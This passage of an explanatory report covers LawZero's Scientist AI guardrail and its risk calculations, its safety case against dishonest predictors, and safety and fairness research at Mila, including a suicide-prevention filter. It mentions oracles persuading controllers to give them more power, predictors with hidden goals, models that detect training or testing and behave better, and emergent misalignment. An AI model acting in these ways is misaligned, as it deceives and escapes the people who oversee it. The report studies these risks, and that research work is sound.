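If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch. Nearly nine-tenths of the estimated risk comes from tampering, the least credible explanation. A system that used only the most credible explanation would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and installed the patch.

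The guardrail would treat unclear rules in a similar way. If the rule is "do not disrupt patient care", an action that takes the booking system down for five minutes may or may not break it. Scientist AI would consider several readings of the rule and estimate the chance that the action breaks the rule under at least one plausible reading.

Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model for this job first, and later to train a full Scientist AI from scratch. The adapted model would be quicker to build but would already have learned to imitate people. They also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which is hard for a small nonprofit to achieve when the largest companies keep releasing better agents.

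### A more cautious estimate

The 10% figure is an average over what might be true. If an attacker has tampered with the patch, the risk is 90%. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that would be unlikely to fall below the true risk. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A vote could overrule that member. Listening to the most worried member would always be safe but might rule out almost everything, so they compromise by listening to the most worried member whose theory is still reasonably credible.

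In the simplest version, the guardrail multiplies each explanation's credibility by its chance of harm, then takes the chance of harm from the explanation with the highest product as its estimate. For the patch, tampering has the highest product, 0.09, so the estimate is 90%. A 1% threshold would block the patch under either the average or this cautious estimate, while a 20% threshold would block it only under the cautious estimate.

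Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough observations, the true risk will be no higher than this estimate. The proof doesn't give a number for "enough", and it assumes that every observation comes independently from the same unchanging source. They therefore derived another version for a changing world. It ranks the explanations by credibility and divides each one's credibility by the total for itself and everything ranked above it:

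Sound patch: 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1

Conflict with equipment: 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22

Tampering: 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1

The guardrail keeps every explanation that scores at least some chosen cut-off, α, and uses the highest chance of harm among them.

| Cut-off α | Explanations kept | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | All three | 0.9 |
| Above 0.1, up to about 0.22 | Sound patch, conflict | 0.05 |
| Above about 0.22 | Sound patch | 0.001 |

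With a high cut-off, this "cautious" method is less cautious than the average and lets the patch through. The proof only supports low ones. The cut-off has to be below the true explanation's starting credibility multiplied by the chance of failure that the user will accept. If the three explanations started out equal and the hospital accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, the limit is:

0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033

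All three explanations then remain on the list, and the estimate is 0.9. Both proofs also require the true explanation to be on the list from the start.

Bengio and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent could make up to 25 pulls, learning from the payouts which of 1,024 possible rules the machine followed. The machine exploded if a payout went above a limit, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous.

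With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected nearly every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high cut-off, explosions were frequent. In between, the guardrail did slightly better or slightly worse than the simple average. The experiment therefore shows the reward lost to caution more clearly than any advantage over averaging.

The choice of threshold mattered too. Even a guardrail that knew the machine's true rule allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10% per pull. If every pull carried exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls would be:

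1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

### The 2026 safety case

These calculations are only useful if the predictor reports its estimates honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) asked how likely training is to produce one that doesn't. Ten of the 16 authors listed LawZero as an affiliation. Only three, including Bengio, listed Mila, and all three also listed LawZero. In 17 months the work had largely moved from Mila to LawZero, though many of the people were the same.

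For Bengio and colleagues, a predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, raises the odds of some chosen harm above a set limit. The harm might be an AI system escaping human oversight or gathering resources for itself. Their case rests on four main assumptions:

- Nobody has picked the training data or the starting credibilities in order to steer the results.
- Training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world because of its answers.
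- Among possible predictors with similar training scores, only a tiny fraction are dangerous.
- Training does not make that fraction very much larger.

They call training that meets the second condition "consequence-invariant". Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but reading one predictor's forecasts makes people calmer and easier to govern. Training must not favour that predictor, even if the effect is welcome. Companies break this condition when they reward a chatbot for pleasing its users.

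The main theorem is short. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training score before training starts, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply it by. Then:

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the chance is no more than one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem is correct, but its usefulness depends entirely on *C* and *R*. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

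Their reason for thinking *R* is small is that a serious harm would take many mistakes that all point the same way. They imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 risky exchanges each, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be:

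0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and they say the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A guardrail that misses one indirect way of talking about suicide would miss it with every user who talks that way, so a single gap could cause thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this in an appendix, where they say dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors they need have little effect on the training score.

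The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes a test that could disprove its assumption that *R* is small. The test is to train predictors from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but the assumption could still be wrong if none were found.

In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, its researchers disturbed the models' internal signals while they processed a sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This strengthens the case for building a different kind of AI, though the experiment didn't test one.

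LawZero acknowledges in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that its argument covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes and larger agents that contain the predictor. Bengio and colleagues add that they haven't shown whether the training data would be good enough to recognise every relevant hazard, or whether several predictors would be safe together. Their arguments for accuracy hold only in the limit of ample data and computing power.

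### Could prediction bring goals back?

For many years, people have proposed safe question-answering systems, or "oracles", and critics have pointed out that an oracle still affects the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warned that a sufficiently skilled oracle could persuade its controllers to give it more power. That paper assumed the oracle already had the goal of escaping. LawZero is trying to solve the problem earlier, by never training the system to have goals.

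Even when a predictor has no goals, though, more than one forecast can prove accurate. Suppose it publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Customers would rush to withdraw their money, and the bank would probably fail. If it published a 2% chance instead, customers would stay calm and the bank would probably survive. Either forecast would be accurate once people had read it, so accuracy alone can't determine which one is published, and whatever does determine it has some control over the bank's future.

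Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but it describes a different world from the one the forecast's readers live in. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues left the choice between forecasts to separate code, which would follow rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. The code has a goal in a sense, but people can see it and argue about it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of answers, which removes the need to pick one.

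The formal version of consequence-invariance also has gaps. In one example from the safety case, forecasts nudge a counter left or right along a number line. A predictor that satisfies the condition could still steer the counter to 0, although it can't steer it to +5 from both sides because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5.

A hidden goal could also form inside the network by accident. The predictor has to support its conclusions with readable statements, which should make such a goal harder to hide, but Bengio and colleagues accept that some of what a network has learned may never appear in words. In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. If a guardrail withheld what it knew about a danger, that could be nearly as bad as lying, unless its users treated every uncertain answer as a reason to stop.

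### An agent built around a predictor

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. This loop would be an agent, even though the predictor itself would have no goals. Bengio and colleagues described this danger themselves. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that an agent could result without any bad intent. For example, someone might ask how to cure cancer, and the best answer might include building an agent to work on it.

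Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger, and they say security, laws and treaties would also be necessary. A copy is a weak check on honest mistakes because it is likely to make the same ones. *AI Safety* recommends adding controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor, which seems sensible.

LawZero now wants to build agents of this kind itself. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero calls such extensions a direction of current research. The published safety case does not cover them, so Bengio's claim has not yet been proven. There is also a commercial reason to build agents, since customers who want an AI to carry out tasks will not be satisfied with a system that only gives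 probabilities.

Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the method would work so well in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero can't settle the question of timing with a safety case. It would have to build a system that keeps up with the agents it is supposed to check.

### Too many explanations

The patch had three explanations and the gambling machine had 1,024, but the real world has far too many to list. Even using wet grass to work out whether it rained means considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause, along with their combinations, so an exact calculation is infeasible.

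Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the answer. Because the training has one correct solution, they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it, whereas in current systems more computing power has sometimes brought more deception. In the meantime, they would estimate the network's error and tighten the thresholds to allow for it. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short explanations in specialised fields.

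The worst kind of error would be to miss an explanation altogether. If the system never thinks of tampering, the credibilities of the other two explanations rise to about 0.78 and 0.22, and the estimated risk becomes:

0.78 × 0.001 + 0.22 × 0.05 ≈ 0.012

The estimate falls from 10% to about 1.2%, so a 2% threshold would let the patch through. The more cautious methods don't help, because they can only choose among explanations the system has considered. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory scientists have proposed, which would reduce the problem for physics or medicine but help less with a new kind of attack.

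### Who decides what counts as harm?

Someone must define "harm" before any of the calculations can begin. Bengio and colleagues call this a human, normative decision and leave it to the system's designers, who also set the acceptable level of risk. For a commercial guardrail, these would presumably be LawZero and its customers. The safety case describes no way to consult the people an AI system would affect, although the organisers of the Montreal Declaration and the Infrared team did consult such people.

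Discrimination could be the chosen harm, since the method can be applied to almost any harm that people can state clearly, but the safety case doesn't discuss it. Bengio and colleagues do call an honest predictor "fair", meaning that no preference has skewed its estimates.

Separating claims from facts might reduce prejudice. LawZero says it would stop the system from absorbing human biases as if they were true. The system would treat a thousand posts claiming that women are bad at engineering as evidence about the people who wrote them. Biased records would be harder to deal with because the events they record can be real. For example, extra arrests in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood did happen, and the system would need to work out that the patrols help to explain them.

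A fairness researcher could also object to blocking any action that breaks at least one plausible reading of a rule, because plausible definitions of fairness can conflict. In the earlier example of a disease that was more common in one community than in another, equal error rates conflicted with equally reliable warnings. If the rule is "treat both communities equally", an imperfect program for detecting the disease will always break one reading of it, so the guardrail would have to block every version, including the best available. Someone has to choose a definition, and the people affected have a strong claim to take part.

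Discrimination also often shows up only across many decisions. When a hiring agent rejects one qualified woman, the guardrail may classify it as an ordinary rejection with little risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result, and they leave that problem for the designers of each system to solve. Fairness researchers already have measures for detecting such patterns in decisions, such as the selection ratio.

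Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that a system may be unable to distinguish "harm has occurred" from "someone has recorded harm". They were thinking of an AI that tampers with the records. Records of discrimination can be incomplete even without tampering, because rejected applicants seldom find out why they were rejected and many never complain.

Finally, a predictor can be honest and still serve one group worse because it has less data about them. The safety case sets such mistakes aside, and an overall test of accuracy could miss them. Suppose a guardrail gives each of 10,000 chatbot replies a 1% chance of causing harm. Half go to people who write in standard English and half to people who write in a dialect:

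| Users | Replies | Predicted harms | Actual harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 5,000 | 50 | 25 (0.5%) |
| Dialect | 5,000 | 50 | 75 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 (1%) |

The total is exactly right. With a threshold of 1.2%, the guardrail approves every reply, although the real risk to dialect speakers is above that limit. Checking the two groups separately would reveal the problem immediately, and LawZero could add that check to its testing once it has a working guardrail.

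## How do safety and fairness research meet at Mila now?

Mila has started safety work of its own since Bengio stepped down as director in March 2025, but most of it is meant to protect people from chatbots rather than to prevent loss of control over AI. Researchers from the fairness and catastrophic-risk sides also share a research group and a federal programme, and they occasionally write papers together.

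### Bengio's successors

Laurent Charlin, an associate professor at HEC Montréal, became interim scientific director in May 2025, according to BetaKit. Hugo Larochelle took over on 2 September. In Mila's (2025) announcement of his appointment, Larochelle spoke of scientific breakthroughs and a positive contribution to society, but neither he nor Valérie Pisano mentioned catastrophic risk.

Two months later, Hemmadi (2025) reported Larochelle's plans in more detail in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*. Larochelle wants more professors and students to do what he calls "AI and x", research that combines AI with another field such as medicine or ecology. In one project, he works with an ecologist and a doctoral student on a model that identifies and counts trees in drone footage. It could help check whether the forests that companies plant to absorb carbon exist.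 He also wants universities to work on problems that industry neglects, such as training AI with much less energy, and he wants to promote AI literacy and responsible adoption.

These priorities are closer to the Montreal Declaration than to Bengio's warnings. Larochelle's views on openness also fit the Declaration. He left Google partly because it had become reluctant to publish its research. Since 2023, Bengio has wanted to consider keeping the code of the most powerful AI systems private. The two men could easily agree on whether to release a tree-counting model, but they might disagree if a Mila laboratory built something dangerous.

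Larochelle can't tell professors what to study, but his job includes deciding who may become affiliated with Mila, Hemmadi reports. This lets him influence which subjects are studied there. Admitting five people who work on loss of control would advance the subject at Mila more than adding it to a list of priorities.

It isn't on the list of six on the web page for Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026*. The page also links to 11 applied projects, including Biasly and Infrared. One is titled "AI alignment for inclusion", which applies the word "alignment", from safety research, to a fairness goal. None of the titles is about loss of control.

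A year earlier, Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* counted Bengio's new work among the institute's achievements, crediting Mila with "leading the launch of LawZero in Canada" and with contributing to the first International AI Safety Report. But when Mila welcomed the federal AI strategy in its June 2026 piece *Canada's National AI Strategy*, the safety project of its own that it mentioned was the AI Safety Studio.

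### A studio for safer chatbots

Mila launched the studio on 10 October 2025, World Mental Health Day. It is one of three studios that Mila set up to turn academic research into working tools, according to *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* in University Affairs, a Canadian higher education magazine. The other two deal with humanity and the climate.

At the launch, Mila (2025) gave the studio three priorities:

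- guardrails that work independently of the chatbot
- "multi-turn benchmarking", or tests of how an AI system behaves over a whole conversation or a series of actions
- alignment, meaning research on bringing language models closer to human values

A laboratory working on catastrophic risk could have the same three priorities. LawZero also wants to build a guardrail, and anyone worried about loss of control needs tests of what agents do over many steps. The studio differs in the harm it chose to work on first, the danger that chatbots pose to young people in psychological distress.

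University Affairs gives the example of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the studio, said that developers designed language models to hold people's attention and give plausible answers, which can put heavy users at risk. Developers usually try to prevent this by giving the model instructions or extra training, but these protections tend to weaken over long, intensive use. A separate filter is less likely to weaken in this way because it doesn't take part in the conversation.

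The money came from what Mila called the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", evidently the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Blake Richards and his colleagues had feared that worry about extinction would draw money away from work on present harms. In this case, a federal AI safety institute paid for such work. Mila did not say how much it received, so the project may be a small part of the institute's spending.

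From 16 to 23 March 2026, Mila held a national hackathon with the telecommunications company Bell, the computing company BUZZ HPC and Kids Help Phone, a Canadian helpline for young people. According to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*, 333 people in 80 teams competed for $10,000 in prizes and a chance at an internship in the studio. Their work was meant to inform a chatbot that Kids Help Phone is developing. They looked for ways to make such a chatbot fail, tightened its rules and created artificial conversations for training. One team had a language model play the young users.

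Some teams tried to detect problems in conversations with neurodivergent users, who may write to a chatbot differently. This is a matter of fairness as well as safety, because a filter that works well on average could still fail an autistic teenager.

### How the suicide-prevention guardrail works

On 9 July 2026 Mila released an early version of the studio's first tool with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free software for online safety (Mila, 2026). Bengio and Pisano posed with the ROOST team for the announcement. The tool detects only chatbot replies that encourage suicide or self-harm or explain how to do it.

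The guardrail is a BERT model, a type of language model that is good at sorting text. It is tiny compared with the models behind today's chatbots and can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics chip. After the chatbot drafts a reply, the guardrail estimates how likely the reply is to be dangerous and flags it if the estimate is above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold and decides what happens next, such as showing the user a helpline number instead of the reply.

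Mila trained the guardrail on artificial examples. ROOST has published the prompts used to generate them, so other developers can adapt the method to another language or social setting. Training on artificial examples avoids using real people's most private conversations, but the examples may not resemble what chatbots write in practice.

ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives two main results. On 1,200 artificial examples that Mila had kept out of the training, the guardrail had an F1 score of 0.99. This score combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous replies that the guardrail flags:

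F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a smaller, handmade set of replies that used indirect or coded language, recall was about 0.89, so the guardrail missed roughly one dangerous reply in nine. This result is probably the better guide to real use, because people in distress often avoid saying plainly what they mean. The 1,200 examples were artificial, like the training data, so they were likely to be easy for the model.

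Even a score of 0.99 could lead to a lot of false alarms, because dangerous replies are rare. Suppose that half of the 1,200 test examples were dangerous and that the guardrail made mistakes on 1% of each half. A chatbot then writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are dangerous, and the guardrail makes mistakes at the same rate:

| | Test examples | Chatbot in use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 600 | 100 |
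| Harmless replies | 600 | 99,900 |
| Dangerous replies flagged | 594 | 99 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 6 | 999 |
| Share of flagged replies that are dangerous | 99% | 9% |

Ten out of eleven flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only adds a helpline number to an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*, but it is worse if the chatbot refuses to talk to a grieving teenager. The studio planned to review the project after a year by looking at the number of cases of distress it had caught and the rate of false alarms, which seem the right measures.

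ROOST also reports that the guardrail consistently has higher recall on this subject than general-purpose filters. This is encouraging, but a filter can raise its recall by flagging more replies, so the comparison would be more informative if it included false-alarm rates.

The guardrail's biggest limitation is that it reads one reply at a time, without the user's messages. Ordinary facts about a medicine are harmless to a nursing student but could be dangerous to someone who mentioned suicide ten messages earlier. Long conversations were a large part of the reason for the project, but the first tool can't follow them. Mila and ROOST are open about this and plan versions that read both sides of whole conversations, work in several languages, or look for encouragement of suicide in chats between people.

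ROOST's announcement doesn't break down results by language, dialect or user group. A fairness researcher at Mila could test whether recall is still 0.89 for teenagers who write in Quebec slang or mix French and English. The experiment would take little effort, since anyone can download the guardrail, and it would combine Mila's expertise in safety and fairness.

So far the project deals only with present harm to identifiable people, such as a teenager in distress, a family in court or the users of a helpline. Mila calls the guardrail the first of a series covering other kinds of harm, and the studio's plan for tests includes agents, so the project could address loss of control later. But the later versions that ROOST describes are still about suicide, and a filter that recognises dangerous sentences would be little use against an agent that breaks into a company's computers without writing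 anything alarming.

### What the policy fellows chose

Mila's AI Policy Fellowship brought the two subjects under one roof for a while. In August 2025, Mila (2025) welcomed 13 fellows from universities, governments, companies and charities, who would each spend six months on a project with advice from researchers. Their themes included AI safety, democracy, equality, climate and Indigenous rights. By subject, the projects were roughly as follows:

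| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Equality, work, education and Indigenous people | 3 |
| AI agents that deceive, pursue the wrong goals or escape oversight | 2 |
| Political persuasion and democracy | 2 |
| Institutions for governing AI, and AI in international courts | 2 |
| Climate and minerals | 2 |
| Chatbots and young people | 1 |
| Public services | 1 |

Zhongtian Sun, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, came closest to Bengio's concerns with a project on deception and misaligned goals in AI agents. Maartje Nugteren, who had worked on AI policy for Meta and the British government, studied how people can oversee agents that communicate with one another. Adio-Adet Dinika, a former platform worker, was furthest from Bengio's concerns and meant something different by "safety" than Sun did. He proposed rules for "algorithmic safety" from the point of view of the workers behind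 AI.

The 17 advisers included two researchers from LawZero, Damiano Fornasiere and Matt MacDermott. Both advised Nugteren, and Fornasiere also advised Moritz von Knebel, who wrote about institutions for governing AI. Ulrich Aïvodji, a Mila member who works on fairness, advised Dinika and a fellow who studied public services. No fellow was advised by both Aïvodji and a LawZero researcher. The matching was sensible, since fellows want advisers who know their subject, but it meant there was little contact between safety and fairness advisers through the shared programme.

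The fellowship ended in 2026 after what Mila had called its "inaugural" cohort. Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* describes it as a success and gives no reason for ending it. Four of the five publications listed there are by members of the original cohort. Two of these are Nugteren's and von Knebel's, and the other two deal with chatbots for young people and with political persuasion.

### A critic and Bengio lead a group together

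The best evidence of a common research plan comes from the research consortium IVADO, which named the leaders of ten research groups in March 2024 (IVADO, 2024). Bengio, Chris Pal of Polytechnique Montréal and Dhanya Sridhar lead Group 10, on AI safety and alignment. Sridhar was one of the three Mila professors who wrote "The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk" the year before.

At a presentation that October, IVADO (2024) listed four lines of research for the group:

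1. measuring and reducing biases and unsafe behaviour in language models
2. explaining the predictions of AI systems whose workings are hard to see
3. making language models easier to interpret by having them learn explicit models of the world
4. promoting safe behaviour when several AI systems interact

The first treats bias and unsafe behaviour as one problem, much as Bengio had argued in his FAQ. The third resembles the world model in Scientist AI. According to IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment*, the group's overall aim is to speed up research that has fallen far behind the release of new models, and one objective is to steer agents towards safe and "ideally prosocial behaviors".

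Sridhar didn't have to change her mind to join, since she had never opposed safety research. She worried that the field would be too narrow, and helping to lead the group gives her some say over that. Her role suggests that the 2023 argument damaged working relationships less than the headlines did.

Bengio kept his place in the group when he gave up IVADO's scientific directorship, the same week he left Mila's. According to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025), the change would give him more time for research on AI security and for international policy. Sridhar leads the group with him, but he was not among her co-authors on a 2026 paper about when researchers can trust explanations of how a model works, a topic that fits the second line of research.

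### The federal safety programme

The Canadian AI Safety Institute also brings the two sides together, though outside Mila. CIFAR runs a research programme for the institute, which it says covers both short-term and long-term risks of the most advanced AI. A month after the institute launched in November 2024, CIFAR appointed two directors for the programme: Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila.

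Régis, who now helps direct federal safety research, comes from the responsible-AI side. She was an editor of Mila's book with UNESCO and advised the policy fellow who studied AI in international courts. She had also commented on a draft of Bengio's essay about rogue AI, so she knows both sets of arguments well.

The programme has funded Gauthier Gidel, a Mila member at the Université de Montréal, to study how attackers can get around the safety training of language models. This is mainly research on misuse. Another project, led by Gillian Hadfield, uses debates between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. CIFAR describes it as an approach to alignment that allows for the variety of human values. The citizens who argued about AlterEgo in a Montreal library faced a similar problem.

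The programme also has a council of experts, and CIFAR (2025) named Benjamin Prud'homme as Mila's representative. He used to run AI for Humanity and was by then vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs. CIFAR also credits him with helping to lead an international project on diversity. His new title is a small sign of a change of direction among Mila's staff, though he seems to have continued his earlier work after adding safety to it.

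### Krueger and Moon

Some people in Montreal who worry about loss of control work outside LawZero. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, was one of Bengio's co-authors on the 2024 paper about extreme AI risks. In the fellowship, he advised Sun on deceptive agents and von Knebel on institutions. If LawZero moved out of the building, students who wanted to study catastrophic risk at Mila could still apply to him.

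Engineers who build aircraft and cars have long had methods for checking that a whole system is safe before anyone uses it. According to McGill University, AI and robotics have no widely accepted equivalent, and AJung Moon's laboratory is trying to develop one. Her team also turns general ethical principles into procedures that engineers can follow to find and reduce possible harms. She leads an IVADO-funded project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics.

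An approach like Moon's makes safety and fairness hard to separate. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that learned to recognise people mostly from pictures of pedestrians. It stops for someone who is standing but is slower to notice someone in a wheelchair. A fairness researcher would call this unequal performance between groups, and a safety engineer would call it a collision hazard. Both would want the robot tested with wheelchairs before it enters the ward.

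Loss of control is harder for this kind of engineering to address because some AI models, unlike aircraft, can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Methods from aviation will need adapting to deal with this, but examining the whole system, including the people around it, would help with either kind of risk.

### One laboratory, two kinds of paper

Golnoosh Farnadi, the fairness researcher who leads Equal Lab, has gone furthest towards combining safety and fairness in her research. Mila (2026) lists Farnadi on three workshop papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference held that April. One examines how asking a language model to reason step by step affects its gender bias. Another studies misaligned objectives among AI agents playing a social deception game, in which some players have secret aims and lie about them. Her collaborator Florian Carichon co-wrote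 both papers, and so has also worked on both bias and misalignment.

The third paper, *Delta-Crosscoder*, has co-authors from both sides. Farnadi and Negar Rostamzadeh, who had examined measures of AI's social effects with Moon, wrote it with Aly Kassem and Thomas Jiralerspong. Jiralerspong also co-wrote two papers that year on preventing or predicting bad behaviour after training. One is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

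A crosscoder is a tool for comparing what happens inside two models. It breaks each model's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a polite tone. It uses the same list of features for both models, so researchers can see which ones are stronger in one than in the other. If the two models are the same system before and after extra training, the differences show what the training changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* deals with cases where the extra training was narrow, so most of the model stays the same and the few features that matter are easy to miss.

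The same comparison could serve both fairness and safety research. If a company trained a model on its past hiring decisions, a crosscoder might show that a feature for men's names had become stronger in the model's recommendations, which would warn the company about discrimination before it rejected any applicants. If a developer trained a model to write software and a feature linked to deceiving users became stronger, that would be a warning about misalignment. In each case, the researcher still has to check that the feature means what it appears to mean and that it influences the model's answers.

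A fairness researcher here took up safety questions with a colleague who already worked on them, which is the sort of evidence that would show integration. The evidence is thin, though, because workshop papers are often early or short versions of research, and *Delta-Crosscoder* is about a method that both sides could use and does not measure both kinds of harm.

Bengio's own papers show less overlap. He is an author of a dozen papers in Mila's lists for ICLR and ICML, another large conference. Mila (2026) published the ICML list before the July meeting. Two of the ICML papers are clearly about safety, one on automatically finding prompts that make language models misbehave and one on harmless-looking requests that lead computer-using agents to do serious damage. He wrote none of the dozen with Farnadi, Moon or Aïvodji.

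He did write two papers with Alex Hernandez-Garcia, who also co-wrote "Irresponsible AI", an ICML paper on the influence of big technology companies over AI research, but both were on battery materials and the design of molecules. Researchers at Mila evidently have no difficulty collaborating with people whose interests differ from theirs.

Titles in the ICML list also suggest that safety is now a normal subject at Mila well beyond Bengio's circle. Gidel co-wrote two papers on why tests of language-model safety are unreliable. Other papers deal with collusion among AI agents and with systems that deceive their developers. None of the main-conference titles contains the word "fairness" or "bias", although Aïvodji presented work on fair models at a workshop. For NeurIPS in December, Mila (2026) lists a paper on the burden of achieving fairness and another on safety alignment, which have no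 authors in common.

The ICLR and ICML lists can mislead because they omit research in both fields. Fairness researchers often publish at specialised conferences instead, and Krueger, who works on safety, appears in neither list.

### How rare is collaboration elsewhere?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two sides work together across the whole field. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including specialised fairness conferences. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that contained at least one of 216 keywords about safety or ethics and that a language model then judged relevant.

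A paper counted as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its keywords came from one side. There were 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, had keywords from both.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, with a link between any two who had written one together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. To see how much of the pattern could be chance, they shuffled the authors' labels at random and measured the network again:

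| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the sides that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row shows a real gap, since a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are less likely to be connected than they would be if the labels were assigned at random. The other rows are less striking than Roytburg and Miller suggest. Contact between the sides does depend on a few very well-connected authors, as they stress, but this is nearly as true with random labels, because a few prolific people hold most networks of co-authors together.

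In Roytburg and Miller's data, just over half of the authors in the network, 2,328 out of 4,564, had used keywords from both sides at some point. Some may have used only one keyword from the other side in ten papers, but the pair's term "schism" sounds too strong for a field where so many people have at least touched on both subjects.

They also say that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, citing the January 2025 International AI Safety Report. That criticism is harsh, because the 2025 edition gave bias nearly as much space as loss of control. It would have been fairer about the 2026 edition, which came out after their paper.

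Their practical suggestions are good. One is to use tools for looking inside models to check for bias as well as hidden goals, and Farnadi's laboratory is already doing something close to this. Another is a shared test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups equally. Mila could try that test on its own suicide-prevention guardrail.

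Nobody has published the share of Mila's papers that combine safety and fairness, or how many of its safety researchers have written papers with its fairness researchers. Finding out wouldn't be hard, since Roytburg and Miller have described the keywords and method they used for a similar count. A count for Mila should also include joint papers between other pairs of subjects there, for comparison.
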